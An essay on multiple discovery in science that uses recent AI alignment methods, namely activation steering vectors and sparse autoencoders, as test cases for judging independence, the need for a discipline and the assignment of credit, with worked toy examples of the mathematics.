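# Independent and simultaneous discovery of alignment methods: was any one discipline necessary, and who gets the credit?

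## What multiple discovery is and why it bears on the need for a discipline

Multiple discovery happens when two or more people or groups, working independently, reach the same result or method. The textbook pairs are Newton and Leibniz on the calculus and Darwin and Wallace on natural selection. It happens in young technical fields too. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, has several recent cases. In autumn 2023, for instance, two groups published sparse autoencoders for language models within weeks of each other. (A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds the internal numbers of a larger one from a few active parts, so that researchers can examine the parts one at a time.)

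If those groups really worked independently, the method would have appeared at about the same time even if one of them had never existed. It is then unclear whether either group was necessary, or whether the field it came from was, either for the people it trained or for the ideas it supplied. Anyone deciding whether to bring physicists or neuroscientists into alignment research has to guess at the answer. The coincidence of dates helps, but less than it seems to, and sociologists have been arguing about why for a century.

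### Multiples, singletons and heroes

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. They argued that once an invention's preconditions are in place, it becomes inevitable and does not depend on any single inventor. For example, at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railroad. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly, *Convergence*, 2010).

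However, the list mixes discoveries made hours apart with discoveries made decades apart. Bell and Gray registered their telephones within hours of each other in 1876. Mendel presented results on heredity in 1865, and other botanists reached some of the same results only in 1900. Kant proposed in 1755 that the solar system condensed out of a cloud, and Laplace proposed it again in 1796 in more scientific detail. Each pair counts as one entry, so although the list is good evidence that repeated discovery is common, it is poor evidence of how long the world would have waited for the second discoverer.

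Robert K. Merton's term "multiples", as he used it in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), refers to similar discoveries that scientists made independently, either at the same time or years apart without the later scientist knowing of the earlier work. A singleton is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one group made.

Two years earlier, in "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery", Merton had argued that multiples were the normal case and singletons needed special explanation, although people had treated multiples as the curiosity. He wrote that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Many apparent singletons are multiples cut short. One person publishes, the others who were close drop the problem, and the record shows a single discoverer.

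Merton had some evidence for this. The historian John Hedley Brooke finds one of the more plausible arguments in scientists' behaviour, since people who worry so much about priority evidently believe that somebody else is about to make the same discovery. *Classics in Historiography of Science* also recounts, from Merton's paper, that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died and that others made them again. This is about as close as history comes to an experiment in which someone withholds a discovery and waits, although it leaves open how long the wait was.

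The thesis is very hard to refute, because a discovery that nobody else would have made and one that five others were about to make can both result in a single paper. Merton seems to have seen this. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) quotes him describing the hypothesis as "apparently incorrigible". Whitty also gives a plausible example of a real singleton. In 1998 Tom Fowler, a doctoral student, proved a graph-colouring conjecture that had stood since 1977. The proof was long, computer-assisted and built on advanced techniques that only a small, well-coordinated circle of mathematicians used. Whitty thinks a simultaneous proof that year was very unlikely. Someone else might have proved it eventually, which is all that "in principle" requires, but knowing that a discovery would be made eventually is of little use to a funder.

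Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test Merton on a much larger scale. Merton had worked from 264 cases, and the largest hand-made collection, Dean Simonton's, reached 1,434 after a decade of searching. Li and colleagues used citations instead. For each article they computed a disruption index,

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ),

where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the article but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. If 60 papers cite only the article, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, D is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. A high score means that later authors stopped going back to the older work. The team took 12,564 articles with at least 100 citations and D above 0.2, found the most-cited reference of each, and treated articles that had displaced the same reference as siblings, that is,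 as a multiple. They conclude that breakthroughs do come in multiples, although the counts did not fit the probability model that usually accompanies Merton's thesis.

This evidence is suggestive, but it is weaker than the headline. Two articles that displace the same reference have a common ancestor by construction, so the method cannot identify discoverers who started from different places. We also cannot tell from a citation count whether one author had seen the other's work. In one of the paper's own examples, Watson and Crick, and Franklin and Gosling, published articles on the structure of DNA in 1953 that displaced Pauling and Corey's triple helix. Li and colleagues call Franklin and Gosling's proposal independent, but Watson and Crick had seen X-ray results from Franklin's laboratory before they finished their model, so the pair is a poor example of two groups working apart. The citation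 data support the claim that breakthroughs cluster around shared starting points.

Merton argued against the heroic theory of discovery, which credits basic advances to genius, so that without Newton there would have been no Newtonian physics. Its traditional rival, the environmental theory, holds that things would have gone much the same without the geniuses. Merton thought each theory was wrong only when pushed to an extreme. On his account, others would eventually have made a scientific genius's discoveries, but it would have taken "a considerable array" of less talented scientists to do it. The heroic theory is therefore partly right, since without the genius the discoveries would presumably have come later.

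### Three claims about what was dispensable

People who cite a multiple discovery often conflate three claims: that a particular group was unnecessary, that its training was unnecessary, and that the ideas of its field were unnecessary. The same discovery can support one of these claims and count against another.

Multiple discovery best supports the claim about the group. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved a founding theorem about which computing problems are hard. Leonid Levin, in Moscow, found something roughly equivalent at the same time. Without Cook, we would still have Levin's result.

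Merton added two cautions. First, we know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so discovery is inevitable only under conditions that nobody has specified. If a funder supports one team instead of ten because a discovery seems inevitable, it may not come, at least for some time. Second, scientists overlook many published findings until someone makes them again, and two announcements are more likely to be noticed than one. Merton called the argument that all discoverers but one are superfluous "logically air-tight and sociologically false". So even if a method would have been discovered without a particular group, that group can still matter a great deal for its adoption.

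We can learn little about whether a discovery required a particular training by counting the discoverers. If ten groups find a method and all ten consist of physicists, we still don't know whether a physicist was required. We learn more from a discoverer who lacked the training. Whitty gives the example of the semiregular tilings, which cover a plane with regular polygons of more than one kind so that every corner looks alike. Kepler described them in 1619. The mathematician Duncan Sommerville rediscovered them in 1905, and Alfredo Andreini, an entomologist, did so in 1907. This suggests that a career in mathematics was not needed, but we can't infer Andreini's training from his occupation, and he may have studied plenty of geometry before he became an entomologist.

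Whatever Andreini's schooling, the work was geometry. This is why the claim about ideas has to be separate from the claim about training. A person can take an idea from a field without having belonged to it, and an idea may be in textbooks open to everyone while only people trained in the field notice what it is good for.

Multiple discoveries can even be evidence for the importance of an idea. Around 2003, at least three independent proofs appeared of a theorem about Moufang loops, algebraic structures that resemble groups but obey a weaker rule of combination. If any one of the provers had never worked on the theorem, the others would still have proved it. But Whitty reports that all three proofs depended on a 70-page classification that Peter Kleidman had produced in 1987. Whitty calls such a result an "unlocking idea". The provers' shared reliance on the classification suggests that it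 was important, but doesn't prove that it was necessary, since a fourth prover might have found a proof that avoided it.

Multiple discoveries are most impressive when the discoverers had no apparent common source. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers, were published in posthumous works by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Historians who examined possible contacts between the two mathematical cultures judged the discoveries independent. Such a pair is evidence against the need for either man or either mathematical tradition. Groups in one modern research field read the same papers and often know each other, so their discoveries will rarely be so clearly independent.

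### Activations, directions and features

Three alignment methods serve as test cases for these distinctions. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's internal numbers while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Sparse autoencoders break the same internal numbers down into components. In inoculation prompting, developers add to the training text an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, so that the trait is weaker later when the instruction is absent. Readers need to know what the internal numbers are to judge whether two groups found the same steering method or the same autoencoder.

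A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each piece of text, and that list is the activation. Real activations run to hundreds or thousands of numbers. Imagine a model whose activations have only two, and suppose that it computes these for four sentences:

| Sentence | Activation | What it is made of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The soup is awful | (4, −3) | soup |
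| The soup is lovely | (7, 1) | soup + praise |
| The hotel is awful | (−4, 3) | hotel |
| The hotel is lovely | (−1, 7) | hotel + praise |

Neither number alone separates praise from complaint. The first number is higher for the awful soup than for the lovely hotel, and the second is higher for the awful hotel than for the lovely soup. But in both cases, changing "awful" to "lovely" adds 3 to the first number and 4 to the second, so in this toy model (3, 4) points in the direction of praise. We can measure how far an activation lies along that direction by multiplying the first number by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adding the results. These weights are 3 and 4 divided by 5, the length of (3, 4). Both complaints come out at 0 and both compliments at 5.

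A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent, such as praise, soup or hotel in the toy model. Steering and sparse autoencoders both depend on the assumption that features correspond to directions. To steer the toy model, a researcher adds (3, 4) to its activation for "The soup is awful". The result is (7, 1), which is exactly the activation for the lovely soup, so the later layers compute what they would if the input had praised the soup.

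The researcher in that example knew which sentences to compare, but a sparse autoencoder works without that information. Given many activations, it searches for a set of directions so that adding a few of them in the right amounts rebuilds each activation. For the table, it could find (3, 4), (4, −3) and (−4, 3), which are three features in a space of two numbers. Each sentence needs at most two of them. Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks do this on a large scale, storing more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction. In real models the sums are only approximate, and a direction that an autoencoder finds may not be one the model actually uses.

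### The order of the checks

Judging a multiple discovery takes six checks. Their order matters because failing an early check changes or removes the later questions. For example, if two groups found different methods that share a name, it is pointless to ask whether they worked independently.

1. Did the groups find the same method?
2. Did they work independently, or did they share a draft, a conversation or a common ancestor?
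3. What training did each group have, and from which fields did it import its ideas?
4. Given those answers, does anything follow about whether a discipline was necessary?
5. If a group or a discipline had been absent, how much later would the method have come?
6. How much credit should each discoverer get?

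## Deciding whether groups found the same method: steering vectors

Whether two groups found the same method depends on how specifically we describe it. At least five groups published steering between May 2022 and October 2023 if we define it as "adding a vector to a model's activations", but only one did if we define it as "adding the difference between two prompts' activations at layer 6". Both descriptions are accurate, and any count of simultaneous discoveries depends on how much detail we include. For example, the six men who claimed to have invented the electric railroad invented the same thing only if we ignore the differences between their railroads.

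Nearly all the methods below share one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + c · v

Here h is an activation at some point in the model, v is the steering vector, c is a number that sets the strength, and h′ is what the later layers receive. The groups differed in how they obtained v and where in the model and the text they added it.

### How each group obtained its vector

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for a vector that would make GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, write one particular sentence. They started with random numbers and added them to the activations at a chosen layer. They calculated how probable the model now made the target sentence, changed the vector slightly in whatever way raised that probability, and repeated. This is gradient descent, the procedure that trains the models themselves,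 except that here it changes only the vector. In symbols,

v = argmax over z of Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z),

where xₜ is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the target sentence, and argmax picks the z that makes the sum largest.

The search worked almost perfectly in the middle of the network. GPT-2 reproduced its target sentences with a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with the intended text) above 99 out of 100 when the vector was at layer 6 or 7 of 12. The score was 34 at the embedding layer, where the model first turns words into numbers, and about 7 just before the output.

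A vector like this stands for one sentence, so steering towards a property such as praise took another step. Subramani and colleagues found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. They then added a multiple of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. With a multiplier of 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". They therefore had a mean difference a year before the 2023 papers, but they computed it from vectors found by gradient descent, not from the activations a model computes when it reads text.

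Alexander Turner's team dropped the search. They described their method, ActAdd, in an online post in May 2023, and Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, set it out formally that August. It goes like this:

1. Write two prompts that contrast in the property, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Pad the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens.
3. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at the input to a chosen layer.
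4. Subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", position by position.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt. At the same layer, add the difference times a strength c, and let the later layers carry on as usual.

With h₊ and h₋ for the two recorded activations, the formula is

h′ = h + c · (h₊ − h₋).

With the love-minus-hate vector, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

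The team's clearest result comes from a wedding vector, made by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". They gave the model the opening "I went up to my friend and said" and generated 200 continuations for each of its 48 layers. At the best layer, the sixth, over 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without the vector. This result comes from one vector and one opening, with the best layer picked afterwards, and a continuation counted if it contained a single word such as "bride" or "married". It is good evidence that the method can work, but it gives little indication of how often. The vector also left the model's general knowledge nearly unchanged on a test of almost 30,000 factual sentences.

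In June 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, introduced a method (ITI) for making a model's answers more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and turned it into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each with a label for true or false. They ran LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on the pairs and recorded the output of every attention head. (An attention head is a component of a layer that moves information between positions in the text.) For each head they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell true answers from false ones by that head's output alone. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. The team kept the top 48 heads, left the others alone, and shifted the output of each one as the model wrote each token:

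a′ = a + α · σ · θ

Here a is the head's output, θ is a direction associated with truth, σ is the standard deviation of the outputs along that direction, and α is the strength. They tried two main choices of θ: the direction of the probe's weights, and what they called the mass mean shift, which runs from the average output for false answers to the average output for true ones.

These details make ITI look less like ActAdd than it is. Each layer combines its heads' outputs by a fixed linear rule, so the shifts within a layer add up to one constant vector. Li and colleagues point out that a developer could write that vector into the model permanently.

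The headline result is that ITI raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. These figures are the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by answering "I have no comment" to everything. The share of true answers alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. Alpaca's multiple-choice score on the same benchmark rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. On plain LLaMA, when each method could use 5% of the questions, ITI reached a combined score of 43.5%, while putting worked examples in the prompt reached 49.5%.

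In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*, a broader programme framed in terms borrowed from cognitive neuroscience. In their basic recipe (RepE), they write texts that should produce different amounts of a concept such as honesty, record the activations, usually at the last token, and subtract the activations in pairs. They then take the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which the differences spread out most. To steer the model, they add that direction to the activations or subtract it. They also tried a "contrast vector", for which they run each new input twice, once with an instruction to be truthful and once with an instruction to be untruthful, and use the difference in activations for that input only.

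Later that month two groups reached a related method from a different starting point. They wanted to know how a language model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, such as hot–cold and big–small for antonyms. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, recorded the average output of each attention head over many such prompts. They next gave the model examples with shuffled answers, restored one head's average output at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten heads with the largest effect and added up their average outputs:

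v = Σ (average output of head j), summed over the ten heads

They added v to the activations about a third of the way through the model, with no examples in the prompt. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% on questions that the model could answer when the prompt included ten examples.

Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson posted *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* within about a day of the function-vector paper. They took the activation at the last position of a prompt with worked examples and used it to replace the corresponding activation for a new question without examples. Their formula is therefore h′ = v, whereas the other groups add a vector to the existing activation.

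### How far apart the recipes can point

Suppose all these groups wanted a direction for truth and used the same data. A two-number example shows when they would get the same vector.

Let activations for true statements average (1, 1) and activations for false statements average (−1, −1). Within each class the first number has variance 4 and the second has variance 1, and the two vary independently. The mean difference is

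(1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2),

which points along (1, 1). The linear discriminant, the direction that best separates the classes, comes from dividing each part of that difference by its variance:

(2/4, 2/1) = (0.5, 2).

The cosine of the angle between the two directions is (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 2) / (√2 × √4.25) ≈ 0.857, so they are about 31 degrees apart. If the two variances were equal, dividing by them would change only the vector's length, and the directions would be the same.

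The discriminant gives more weight to the second number because it is less noisy. If the activations follow bell curves, the discriminant sorts about 87% of statements correctly, against 81% for the mean difference. But the mean difference has an advantage for steering, because adding (2, 2) to the average false statement gives (1, 1), the average true one. No multiple of (0.5, 2) does that, because it changes the second number four times as much as the first.

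Principal components can give a third direction. Suppose we pair true and false statements at random and vary the order of subtraction. Apart from their sign, the differences average (2, 2), and their variances are 8 and 2, twice the original values. The first principal component is the leading eigenvector of the matrix with rows (12, 4) and (4, 6), which points along (2, 1). This is 18 degrees from the mean difference, on the opposite side from the discriminant, because principal components follow the largest spread whether or not truth causes it. If we instead pair statements that are alike in everything except truth, most of the noise cancels and the component moves back towards (1, 1). Zou and colleagues report that such pairs can give better results.

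Using a single pair is riskier than averaging over many. If the true statement is at (3, 1) and the false one is at (−2, 0), their difference is (5, 1), which is 34 degrees from the mean difference. ActAdd relies on a person to choose prompts that match well.

So the recipes agree when the data are well matched or the noise is even, and they can disagree a good deal otherwise. "Training" a direction and "just averaging" are also less distinct than they sound. If a probe of the kind used in ITI starts with zero weights and is trained on equal numbers of true and false statements, its first step of gradient descent goes exactly along the mean difference, which is the direction the averaging recipe gives. In the example above, further training would gradually turn the probe towards the discriminant.

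### Which details changed the results

The example suggests that the direction that best detects a property may not be the best one for steering. Both groups that compared directions found this. In Li and colleagues' comparison on plain LLaMA, the combined score for true and informative answers was 30.5% with no intervention, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's weights and 42.3% with the mean difference. Zou and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they tested directions for how good or bad an outcome is. The direction from logistic regression, a standard kind of probe, classified scenarios most accurately but hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference between class averages did best overall across their tests.

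Selecting heads also improved the results. ITI scored 42.3% when the team shifted only the selected heads and 35.4% when they shifted all of them. Todd and colleagues compared function vectors, which they built from selected heads, with the average activation of a whole layer. With no examples in the prompt, adding the layer average scored 9.5% and adding the function vector scored 57.5%. With shuffled examples, the scores were 79.5% and 90.8%. The layer average resembles the task vector of Hendel and colleagues, but this is not a fair test of their method, because they overwrite the activation instead of adding to it.

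Zou and colleagues compared ActAdd with RepE by measuring multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA for two sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat. They tested a variant of ActAdd that used only the last token, which they found worked better than the original.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| ActAdd variant | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Principal component of differences | 34.1% | 42.4% |
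| New difference for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |

On the smaller model, vectors from a prompt pair and from a principal component performed almost the same. Recomputing the difference for each input gained nearly 14 points but took more than three times as much computation. Anyone judging by the mathematics would probably have guessed the reverse, since a principal component looks like the bigger departure from ActAdd.

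Later work has made these early figures look more fragile. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types shifted behaviour as intended on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. Vectors from different prompt types often pointed in different directions, yet no type clearly worked better than the others. Steering worked better when the individual differences averaged to make a vector pointed in similar directions, which fits the two-number example. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, found on two of Google's Gemma models that asking for a concept in the prompt steered better than any method that changed activations. This was less of a reversal than it may seem, because worked examples had already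 outperformed ITI in one of the ITI paper's own comparisons.

These findings affect how specifically we should describe the method. If seven ways of building a vector give different directions and about equally good results, it makes little sense to treat each as a separate discovery. The findings have no bearing on who discovered steering, since an unreliable method can still have several discoverers.

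### Choosing the level of description

The methods sort themselves differently at each level of detail.

| Description | Methods that fit | Earliest of these |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change a language model's activations while it runs, to steer the text | All of those above, and an earlier method called PPLM | 2019 |
| Add a fixed vector to the activations, leaving the model's weights alone | The 2022 sentence vectors, ActAdd, ITI, RepE, function vectors | May 2022 |
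| Make that vector from the difference between activations for contrasting texts | ActAdd, ITI, RepE | May 2023 |
| Use one pair of prompts, position by position, at one layer | ActAdd | May 2023 |

The work in the top row spans four years, so it would be odd to call it simultaneous. The bottom row has only one entry. The nearly simultaneous work is in the third row, where ActAdd and ITI appeared within about a month of each other.

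This makes it easy to pick a description that gives the count one wants. Someone could choose the second row to show that Turner's team was dispensable, or the fourth to show that it was unique. The best protection is to decide what the count is for and fix the description before checking who fits it. If the question is whether the field would still have had a low-compute way to steer models without a given team, the right description is the broadest one under which each method could do the others' job. If the question is who deserves credit for a particular recipe, the description has to include whatever made that recipe work.

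By the first standard, ActAdd and ITI are close substitutes. ITI needs labelled examples, while ActAdd needs only two prompts, so a user can try a new vector in minutes. But Li and colleagues needed as few as 40 examples to find their attention heads and directions. Somebody who had only ITI could get to something like ActAdd by using one pair of examples and not selecting heads. Somebody who had only ActAdd could move towards ITI by averaging over more pairs. Neither step looks hard, although such steps always look easier in hindsight.

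ITI and ActAdd share a core method, but they are different under the second standard because each added something of its own. ITI gained about seven points by choosing which attention heads to steer, a step ActAdd doesn't have. ActAdd showed that two short prompts could be enough to produce a steering vector.

The 2022 sentence vectors are harder to classify. They fit the second row exactly and include a subtraction of averages. But each one needs its own run of gradient descent, and they did not show whether the activations that a model computes from ordinary text would work as steering vectors. This was still uncertain in 2023, because GPT-2's training had never included continuing from a mixture of activations from three different prompts, and the model might have produced gibberish. The third row seems the fairest description of what was new that year, with the work of Subramani and colleagues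 as a shared precursor.

Function vectors and task vectors are a separate pair. Both groups found that a vector taken from a model's activations on worked examples can make the model do the task without those examples. The two methods share that general description but differ in detail. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of selected attention heads, while a task vector is a whole activation copied from the model.

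### Who knew of whom

The function-vector and task-vector papers came out about a day apart, so neither group can have built on the other's published paper. They could still have heard about each other's work in conversation or from a shared colleague.

RepE counts as a development of the method, not a third discovery of it, even though its vocabulary is quite different. Zou and colleagues cite both ITI and ActAdd, describe their methods as "building on this line of work", and run a version of ActAdd as a baseline.

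Turner and colleagues, who developed ActAdd, write that ITI "independently developed a similar method". Their statement deserves some weight because their post came first, so they had something to gain from claiming that ITI built on it. But they can vouch only for how they developed their own method. ITI was not public when they posted, so any influence through publications would have run from their team to the ITI team, and only the ITI team knows when it had the idea.

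Li and colleagues cite the May post, next to the 2022 paper, as earlier work on steering vectors, but this is weaker evidence against independence than it may seem. The version of their paper with this citation also links to an edited LLaMA 2 model. Meta released LLaMA 2 in July 2023, so this version is later than the June original and cannot by itself establish what the team had read by June. Even a citation in the June original would mean only that they had seen the post before they finished writing. Authors often add a citation to a rival's work in the last week, and a few weeks is a short time to conceive the method, train probes on every head and run all the comparisons.

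Each team had also done earlier work that leads naturally to steering a language model. Before ActAdd, Turner's group had added vectors to the activations of a small maze-solving network, and could make it ignore the cheese it normally moved toward. Before ITI, Kenneth Li and colleagues had edited the activations of a model trained on the board game Othello, which changed the moves it predicted. These projects are better evidence of independence than the presence or absence of a citation, because they show how each group could plausibly have reached the method without the other.

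The two teams did have contacts and sources in common, however. Both papers thank Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two prominent researchers on the inner workings of neural networks. Olah and Nanda commented on a draft of the ActAdd post, and the ITI team credits them with "helpful discussions". Nothing suggests that either of them passed the idea from one team to the other. Both papers also cite the 2022 sentence vectors and work by Collin Burns and colleagues on finding directions for truth in activations. A citation doesn't prove that a team started from the cited work, since the team may have found that work while writing up, but two groups with this many shared sources are less independent than Seki and Bernoulli were.

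Most likely, the two teams arrived at the core method separately, building on the same recent work, and Li's team learned of the ActAdd post before or soon after publishing. A dated notebook or code repository from spring 2023 could disprove this.

### Older versions of the idea

The idea of adding a meaningful difference to a vector is at least ten years older than ActAdd. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues trained small networks that gave every word a vector, and found that rough arithmetic worked on the vectors. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" worked as a direction for gender.

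Researchers on image generation took this further. Their models produce a picture from a list of numbers called a latent vector. Tom White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, averaged the latent vectors of smiling faces, subtracted the average for faces without a smile, and called the result a smile vector:

v = average(smiling) − average(not smiling)

Adding more of the smile vector made a face smile more broadly. Its formula is the same as that of the mass mean shift in ITI, with smiling in place of true and latent vectors in place of attention head outputs. White also found a problem that applies to language models. Women smiled more often than men in the photographs, so an uncorrected smile vector also made faces less masculine, and White had to balance the averages by gender.

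The early language-model method closest to steering vectors is the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) of Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues (2019). They steered text towards a topic or sentiment by attaching a separate classifier to the model and using the classifier's gradients to adjust the model's stored activations. Like steering vectors, PPLM changed activations and left the weights alone. But it recomputed the change during generation, with repeated forward and backward passes through the network, so it had no fixed vector that a user could save and add again later.

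If the formula alone defines the method, White had it in 2016 and the groups of 2023 rediscovered it or carried it over to language models. There is a decent argument that this definition is too loose. White's image generator learned in training to turn latent vectors into faces, so it is not very surprising that it could handle a slightly different latent vector. A language model's middle layers receive only the output of earlier layers. Showing that they tolerate additions was a separate finding, and PPLM and the 2022 work on sentence vectors had already shown much of this. By May 2023, the remaining step was to combine a formula from image models with an intervention that language researchers already used. Merton would probably have expected two teams to do so within a month or so of each other.

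The 2023 papers acknowledge these precursors unevenly. Turner and colleagues credit word vectors, smile vectors and PPLM, which they call "an early antecedent", and they name the 2022 paper among the pioneers of the approach. Zou and colleagues discuss word vectors and the editing of image models' latent spaces. Todd and colleagues also test whether word-vector arithmetic could explain their function vectors, and conclude that it can't fully, partly because a single fixed offset between word vectors cannot turn every word into its opposite.

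Li and colleagues trace the idea of perturbing activations to PPLM and similar methods. Their review of earlier work does not mention word vectors or smile vectors, though they connect the mean shift to a transformation used to change the style of images. They may have known about the smile vector and thought it too distant to cite, or they may have arrived at the same subtraction without it, which would not be surprising for such a simple formula.

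## Tracing whether groups worked independently: sparse autoencoders

The ActAdd and ITI teams left few signs of what each knew about the other in spring 2023, so we can judge their independence only by plausibility. Sparse autoencoders are a better test case because the researchers involved posted results, replications and acknowledgements at nearly every step. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) presented the method in September. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, presented a very similar one on 4 October. In an online discussion, one commenter took this as a sign of multiple discovery and inferred that no single team was critical.

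The inference is half right. To see which half, we need to know how the method works and where each team got it.

### More features than neurons

A neural network would be easier to understand if each neuron stood for one thing, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, would explain this because the features have to share neurons.

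Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this at Anthropic in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to inspect completely. One network had to store five features in two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

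In the pentagon, features interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its neighbours. The network can filter out these small false readings as long as few features are active at once, so superposition helps only when features are rare.

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition. Developers could build models without it, find an ordinary model's feature directions after training, or combine the two. They described the second as "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem". Sparse coding is closely related to dictionary learning, and the later papers use both names for finding a set of directions such that each data point can be rebuilt from a few of them. Elhage and colleagues also warned that the problem would be enormous for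 a large model, with millions of neurons and billions of tokens.

### How the autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is one of the simplest ways to attempt that search. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it takes an activation x and computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a learned offset b_d from the activation, multiplies by a matrix Wₑ, adds another offset bₑ, and replaces every negative result with zero (ReLU). The output f lists the strength of each feature. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, sums the results, and adds b_d back. The directions are the columns of W_d and together form the dictionary.

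Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss small, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use a little of every feature for each activation. The penalty grows with each strength, so training pushes most strengths to zero. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

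The two-number model from earlier shows the steps. Its activation for "The soup is lovely" was (7, 1). Suppose an autoencoder has learned directions for praise (0.6, 0.8), soup (0.8, −0.6) and hotel (−0.8, 0.6), uses the same directions to encode, and has offsets of zero. The encoder computes

- praise: 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5
- soup: 0.8 × 7 − 0.6 × 1 = 5
- hotel: −0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 1 = −5, which ReLU turns into 0.

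The decoder then rebuilds the activation from two features:

5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (3, 4) + (4, −3) = (7, 1).

The reconstruction is perfect, but its total loss isn't quite the lowest possible. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the autoencoder sets each strength to 4.9, the reconstruction is (6.86, 0.98), the squared error is 0.02, and the penalty falls to 1.96, for a total of 1.98. The L1 penalty therefore makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the strength of every feature.

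### The two papers of autumn 2023

The two teams studied different parts of different models. Cunningham's team worked mainly on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Anthropic's team worked on an MLP layer, a block of neurons that transforms what it reads from the stream.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
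| Date | September 2023 | 4 October 2023 |
| Language model | Pythia, with 70 million and 410 million parameters | A one-layer model trained for the purpose |
| Part of the model | Mainly the residual stream, 512 or 1,024 numbers wide | An MLP layer of 512 neurons |
| Training data | 5 to 50 million activations | 8 billion activations |
| Encoder and decoder | Tied: one matrix does both jobs | Untied: two separate matrices |
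| Dictionary | Twice the width of the stream in the main comparison | 4,096 features in the main run, up to 131,072 in others |

The difference in scale is large. Anthropic used at least 160 times as much data, while a training run by Cunningham and colleagues took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. But the equations are nearly the same. Cunningham's team computed

x̂ = Mᵀ ReLU(Mx + b),

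where Mᵀ is the matrix M with its rows and columns swapped. They minimised the same kind of loss, a squared error plus an L1 penalty.

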